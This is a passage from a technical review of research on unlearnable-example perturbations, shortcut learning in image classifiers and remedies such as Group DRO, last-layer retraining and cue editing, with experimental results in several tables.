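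Networks trained on error-maximizing perturbations learn the best features because the patterns in these perturbations also occur in clean photographs. The new last layer only has to connect the patterns to the right labels. The features kept improving throughout training, even while accuracy on clean images remained low.

With autoregressive perturbations and class-wise random noise, useful features appeared early and then deteriorated as the network learned the synthetic pattern. Networks learn error-minimizing perturbations quickly from the start, which leaves little time for useful features to form.

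The two class-wise results support this explanation. Class-wise random noise and class-wise error-minimizing perturbations are both linearly separable, and orthogonal projection removes both, but their best features differ by more than 32 percentage points. How soon the network learns a cue seems to matter more here than how simple the finished cue is.

The results also depend on the network's design. With autoregressive perturbations, the best result was 60.53% for a vision transformer but 36.98% for VGG16, hardly better than VGG16's random features. For GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, features trained on sample-wise error-minimizing images did worse than random, untrained ones (41.08% compared with 48.08%).

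Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also argue that every network learned something useful, because its loss after the repair was lower than the loss with random features. This is weak evidence because the loss with random features was 2.379, which is higher than the 2.303 a classifier would get by assigning a probability of 10% to every class.

Even the best result is more than 24 points below the 94.37% that ResNet-18 reached with ordinary training on clean images. The figures are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best saved network by its test accuracy. Training only a new last layer may not be the best use of clean images either, since Huang and colleagues reached 84.30% by training the whole network, though with twice as many clean images.

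*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* tried to measure the damage to features without training a new last layer. The researchers shifted the parameters of one layer at a time by a small amount and recorded the largest change in training loss. They called parameters "learnable" if this change exceeded a threshold, then calculated the ratio of learnable parameters to those in a network trained on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.187 for error-minimizing perturbations and 1.639 for error-maximizing ones, which agrees with the retraining results. But it was lowest for the one-pixel shortcut (0.157), whose features were better than those from error-minimizing images. On 100 ImageNet classes, DeepConfuse had a ratio of 1.828 although accuracy was only 5%. The ratio therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the features are useful.

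### Starting from pretrained weights

Most tests of unlearnable examples start with random weights, but many developers start with a pretrained network. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every layer of ImageNet-trained networks on altered CIFAR-10 images. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images was 84.10% after training on clean data, 61.82% with error-minimizing perturbations, 82.72% with TUE and only 23.17% with GUE. The larger ResNet-50 reached 71.42% with GUE.

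Li and colleagues explain that pretraining makes it easy for the network to predict labels from the objects, so it does not have to rely on the planted cue. In the two-weight example, this would be like enlarging the object cue before training. They tested this explanation by replacing more and more of the pretrained layers with random ones, and accuracy fell steadily. The benefit of pretraining also depends on the task. On SVHN's house numbers, which have less in common with ImageNet's photographs, ResNet-18 reached 37.55% accuracy with error-minimizing perturbations and 90.96% with clean images.

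The fine-tuning was unusually gentle, which may have helped preserve the pretrained features. Even on clean images, accuracy was about ten points below what ResNet-18 normally reaches when trained from random weights.

In May 2026, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, examined what happens when a developer also freezes some of the pretrained layers. ResNet-18 has four main blocks. Freezing the first two gave much higher accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images than freezing the last two:

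| Training images | No frozen blocks | First two blocks frozen | Last two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40% | 90.54% | 93.42% |
| Error-minimizing | 18.47% | 64.93% | 43.15% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17.25% | 45.76% | 24.83% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 67.12% | 14.57% |
| Autoregressive | 13.91% | 79.27% | 12.41% |

Wang and colleagues treat the column without frozen blocks as training from scratch. If it is, the difference between the first two columns reflects both loading the pretrained weights and freezing them. The last column helps separate these effects, since it shows that the pretrained weights gave almost no protection against NTGA and autoregressive perturbations when the early blocks could still change.

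The researchers call the frozen early blocks a semantic filter. These blocks learned to respond to patterns in natural images, and the perturbations do not match those patterns, so little of the planted signal reaches the layers that are still learning. To support this explanation, they compared the features of clean and altered images. The cosine similarity between them (1 for vectors that point in the same direction) was above 0.98 in the frozen early blocks but fell steadily from layer to layer in networks trained from scratch.

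They trace the mismatch to frequency, because the perturbations have relatively more power than photographs at middle and high frequencies. This part of the explanation is less secure, because photographs are so weak at high frequencies that even a perturbation with equal power at every frequency would show the same difference. Freezing the early layers also prevents them from developing a detector for the planted cue, whatever its frequency. A control with frozen random layers would help show how much the pretrained filters contribute.

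Owners can also adapt their perturbations to pretraining. Li and colleagues computed perturbations strong enough to make a pretrained surrogate misclassify images, which lowered ResNet-18's accuracy after fine-tuning to 14.40%. Wang and colleagues computed perturbations for one set of frozen weights and found that accuracy was about 28% on a network with the same weights, but 45% or more on networks with other weights.

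### Other tasks

Perturbations that spoil image classification do not necessarily spoil other uses of the images. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* tested error-minimizing, autoregressive and one-pixel perturbations on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with labels for many tasks. A single network learned to classify the scene, find key points, estimate depth and divide the image into regions. The researchers report that the perturbations had little effect on any of these tasks, about as much as random noise did.

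A class-wise cue can predict one label for the whole image but contains no information about the depth of each pixel, so it is unsurprising that the network still learned depth. More surprisingly, the perturbations also failed to prevent scene classification when the network learned all four tasks together. The researchers suggest that the tasks push the shared parameters in different directions. Alternatively, the other tasks may force the network to learn about objects and surfaces, which helps it classify the scene. The experiment used a small part of Taskonomy, so the result may not hold for larger training sets.

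### What each test can show

A simplified version of the Waterbirds dataset shows why we can't learn much about a network's features from one accuracy figure. In the real training set, the background matches the bird in 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95%. Let o be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let b be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. A positive score means the network predicts "waterbird".

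Network A has only the background feature and computes the score b. Network B has both features and computes o + 4b. On a waterbird over land, A's score is −1 and B's is 1 − 4 = −3, so both are wrong. They give the same answer to every ordinary image, but their features are very different:

| Test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution images | 95% | 95% |
| Mismatched images only | 0% | 0% |
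| Background removed (b = 0) | 50%, by guessing | 100% |
| New last layer, tested on equal groups | 50% | 100% |

Network A scores 95% with a feature that is useless for recognising birds, and no choice of weights can repair it. Network B has a perfect feature for recognising birds but scores 0% because of the weight it puts on the background. Setting that weight to zero would repair it.

| Test | What a high score shows | What a low score can hide |
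|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | At least one cue predicts the label in this source | Useful features with badly chosen weights |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | The network does not depend on a cue that fails in the new source | Useful features that a stronger cue outweighs |
| Accuracy without a suspected cue | The network can classify these images without that cue | A rule that works on normal images but not on edited ones |
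| Accuracy with a new last layer | A weighted sum of the features predicts the label | Information that only a nonlinear rule can use |

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that passing a test for a known shortcut does not show that a network uses meaningful features, because it may rely on an unknown shortcut instead.

Removing a cue can also introduce a new one. In the handwritten-digit experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues noted that a blank top half could resemble a one, which has fewer white pixels than a zero. Reversing the cue avoids blank regions. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) used chest X-rays with a different symbol for each finding. One test set had the symbol on every image with the finding, and another had it on every image without the finding. A network that relied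 on the symbol would do very well on the first set and very badly on the second, although both contain the same kind of mark.

Even reversing a cue can fail to reveal a shortcut if several cues point to the same answer. Suppose eight cues each add 1 to the correct score. Reversing one lowers the total from 8 to 6, so the prediction stays the same. Alavi observed this with eight planted cues in CIFAR-10 images. Counting changed predictions revealed none of the cues in three of five runs, whereas measuring changes in the score revealed all eight. An auditor should therefore record the network's scores as well as its final answers.

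Last-layer retraining comes closest to testing whether useful features exist, but it does not show whether the original classifier uses them. Its result also depends on the new training images, so a comparison with random features is necessary. If the label can be computed from the features only as an exclusive-or of two values, a new linear layer will fail to recover it, even though a small nonlinear network could.

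### When suppressing one shortcut exposes another

Removing a network's reliance on one shortcut can make its errors on another worse. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and others, 2023) documented this effect, and Alavi proposed an explanation based on adding up the evidence from each cue. Suppose a network gives the bird a weight of 2, the background 2.5 and a watermark 1. A cue adds its weight to the correct score when it agrees with the label and subtracts it when it is misleading:

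| Image | Original score | After removing reliance on the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| All cues agree | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both mislead | −1.5 | −0.5 |

In images with a misleading background, the watermark and the bird together had outweighed the background. Without the watermark, the network gets those images wrong, even though its weight on the background has not changed. The lowest score in the table still rises, from −1.5 to −0.5.

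Alavi tested this on bird photographs with both a background cue and a watermark, giving every training image a randomly chosen watermark setting and fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the result. Accuracy on images where only the background was misleading fell from 91.9% to 86.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomising the background instead lowered accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

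Adding up the evidence is a reasonable approximation here, because Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that the scores of Waterbirds networks were close to the sum of separate scores for the bird and the background. The effect can be much larger when more cues are present. In Alavi's experiment with eight cues in CIFAR-10, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

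Even if the additive explanation is correct, retraining could also make the network learn the remaining shortcut more strongly, as gradient starvation would predict. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, still describes the interaction between shortcuts as unknown.

### Remedies and what they require

No method can identify a shortcut from the training images and labels alone. Alavi cites a 2022 proof that two situations can produce identical training data but differ in which cue stays reliable. Every remedy therefore uses outside information, such as knowledge of the cue, labels for each group, or images in which the cue no longer works.

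Group DRO uses group labels to give more weight to groups with a high loss during training. Just Train Twice trains one network, finds the images it gets wrong, and gives these more weight when training a second. It needs group labels only for tuning. Alavi compared these methods with others, starting from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 each time. UrbanCars is a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

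| Method | Extra information | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels for the training images | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Group labels for a validation set | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Group labels for a small separate set | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | Class labels for a validation set | 85.6% | 88.5% | 82.4% |
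| Exact edits | Known cues and a way to change them | 94.0% | 94.1% | not available |
| Generated edits | Captioning and image-editing models | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% |

Exact edits worked best where they were possible. These benchmarks make them unusually easy, though, because their creators assembled the pictures from separate objects and backgrounds. Few hospitals could replace a scanner's influence on an X-ray so precisely. When Alavi used an image-editing model instead, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from land to water or from water to land.

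An edit can also damage the object and make its label wrong. In the experiment with backgrounds and watermarks, Alavi randomised only the background and replaced the bird in 5% of the training images with one from the other class. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A developer who relies on automatic edits therefore needs to check a sample by eye.

The differences between the methods that use group labels are less certain. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 81.1% for Just Train Twice on CelebA, while Alavi reported 49.8%. The two papers' figures for deep feature reweighting were much closer, at 88.3% and 89.9%. Alavi used the same optimiser for every method and always took the final network, which may have disadvantaged methods that need careful tuning.

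Other remedies require only a rough idea of the cue. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) trained a second network to alter a limited share of each image before classification. For a small coloured dot, the best limit was about 2.5% of the image, close to the dot's area. The method raised accuracy from 52.4% to 61.0% on ImageNet photographs with a watermark, but lowered it from 78.9% to 76.1% when there was no watermark. It is designed for cues that cover a small part of the image, so it would not suit a cue spread over the whole image, such as a tint. Compression and frequency pruning act on the whole image, but they work only if the cue lies in the colours or frequencies they remove.

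For planted cues, clean images are often more useful than group labels. Every image in the altered training set contains the cue, so there is no group without it that a method could weight more heavily.

### Larger pretrained models

Pretraining makes shortcuts easier to repair but does not reliably prevent them. All the networks in Alavi's comparison were pretrained on ImageNet, yet ordinary fine-tuning still left worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars at 20.0%. Training a new last layer raised it to 86.9%, so most of the necessary features were already present.

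Alavi repeated the experiment with backgrounds and watermarks on a vision transformer from CLIP, which had been trained on a much larger collection of images and captions. Randomising one cue again lowered average accuracy on images where only the other cue was misleading. This happened whether Alavi fine-tuned the whole model or trained only a new last layer on fixed features. In the second case, the shortcut must have come from the new last layer alone, because the features were learned from data without the planted link between watermarks and bird types.

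The transformer, ViT-B/16, is small compared with the largest models in use in 2026, and one architecture cannot show how the problem changes with size. Şirin and colleagues also found mixed results for the pretrained models they tested, and in the study by Cooke and colleagues, several of the chest X-ray models that responded to the wrong findings were recent foundation models. A broader set of features gives the last layer more ways to recognise the object but also more cues it could use, and ordinary training still favours the cues that best fit the training labels.
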